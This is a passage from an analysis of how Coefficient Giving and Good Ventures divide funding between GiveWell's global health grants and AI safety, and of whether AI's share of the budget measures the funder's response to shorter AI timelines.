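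Coefficient Giving's statements support the reply. Berger wrote in a March letter that nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, and by September Coefficient Giving was expanding its work on AI, biosecurity, health and farm animals at the same time. Limited staff time was also holding back AI grants, so moving $100 million from malaria nets to AI would not have produced $100 million of good AI grants in 2026.

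Over a longer period, though, the causes still compete for money. The $4.5 billion committed to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028 is about a fifth of the $21 billion that the couple and Good Ventures held in late 2025. Unless the fortune grows or new donors replace the money, whatever is spent on nets in 2027 won't be available for AI in 2032. Spending this much on health could also reduce the reserve that Karnofsky had wanted for a "crunch time" before transformative AI. Berger acknowledged in his letter that some choices between worldviews were still zero-sum.

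Whether AI would be the better use of Good Ventures' money depends partly on how much new donors give to it. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger expected historically large increases in giving to AI safety. If he is right, later donors will fund many of the best AI projects, and Good Ventures' next dollar will do less there, just as the expectation of FTX's money once lowered the value of catastrophic risk grants. In that case, Good Ventures could expect short AI timelines and still have good reason to give a larger share to health.

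Another objection was about which charities would benefit. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* argues that large international organisations are best placed to absorb money this quickly, because they already have the staff, legal arrangements and financial systems. GiveWell has said it is looking for bigger opportunities, which supports this. Another reader suspected that cuts to American foreign aid explained the gift better than anything to do with AI. The July announcement doesn't give the cuts as a reason, and GiveWell attributes only about $50 million of the more than $400 million it had granted by July directly to needs the cuts created.

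### What AI's share leaves out

AI received about 35% of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025. Its share in 2026 would be about 50% counting only the $373 million in GiveWell grants made by the end of November, or 38% counting the whole $1 billion commitment to GiveWell. Both estimates assume that AI receives $1 billion, biosecurity $150 million, and everything else apart from GiveWell about $480 million, as in 2025. Using the lower GiveWell figure, the total is about $2 billion, which is what Smith reported Coefficient Giving was on track to give. Both shares are probably somewhat high, since the other programmes were growing too.

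The effect could be larger in 2027. If Good Ventures spreads the malaria money evenly over two years, GiveWell will receive $2.5 billion that year. If the other amounts stay the same, an AI budget of $1.5 billion would be more than four times the 2025 figure but only 32% of the total. Measuring the response to shorter timelines by AI's share would then suggest that Coefficient Giving cared less about AI than in 2025.

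The share of its assets that a funder spends each year, calculated separately for each portfolio, is a better measure of speed. It would rise if the funder spent its existing money sooner, and stay level if spending grew only because its assets had grown. But it would not distinguish a response to shorter timelines from a response to expected new donors, whose money isn't counted in the funder's assets. The mix of health grants also provides some evidence, because shorter timelines favour bed nets and vaccinations over research that will take 15 years to save lives. Coefficient Giving's large commitments to GiveWell fit that pattern, but Coefficient Giving has a simpler explanation, that such programmes are easier to expand.
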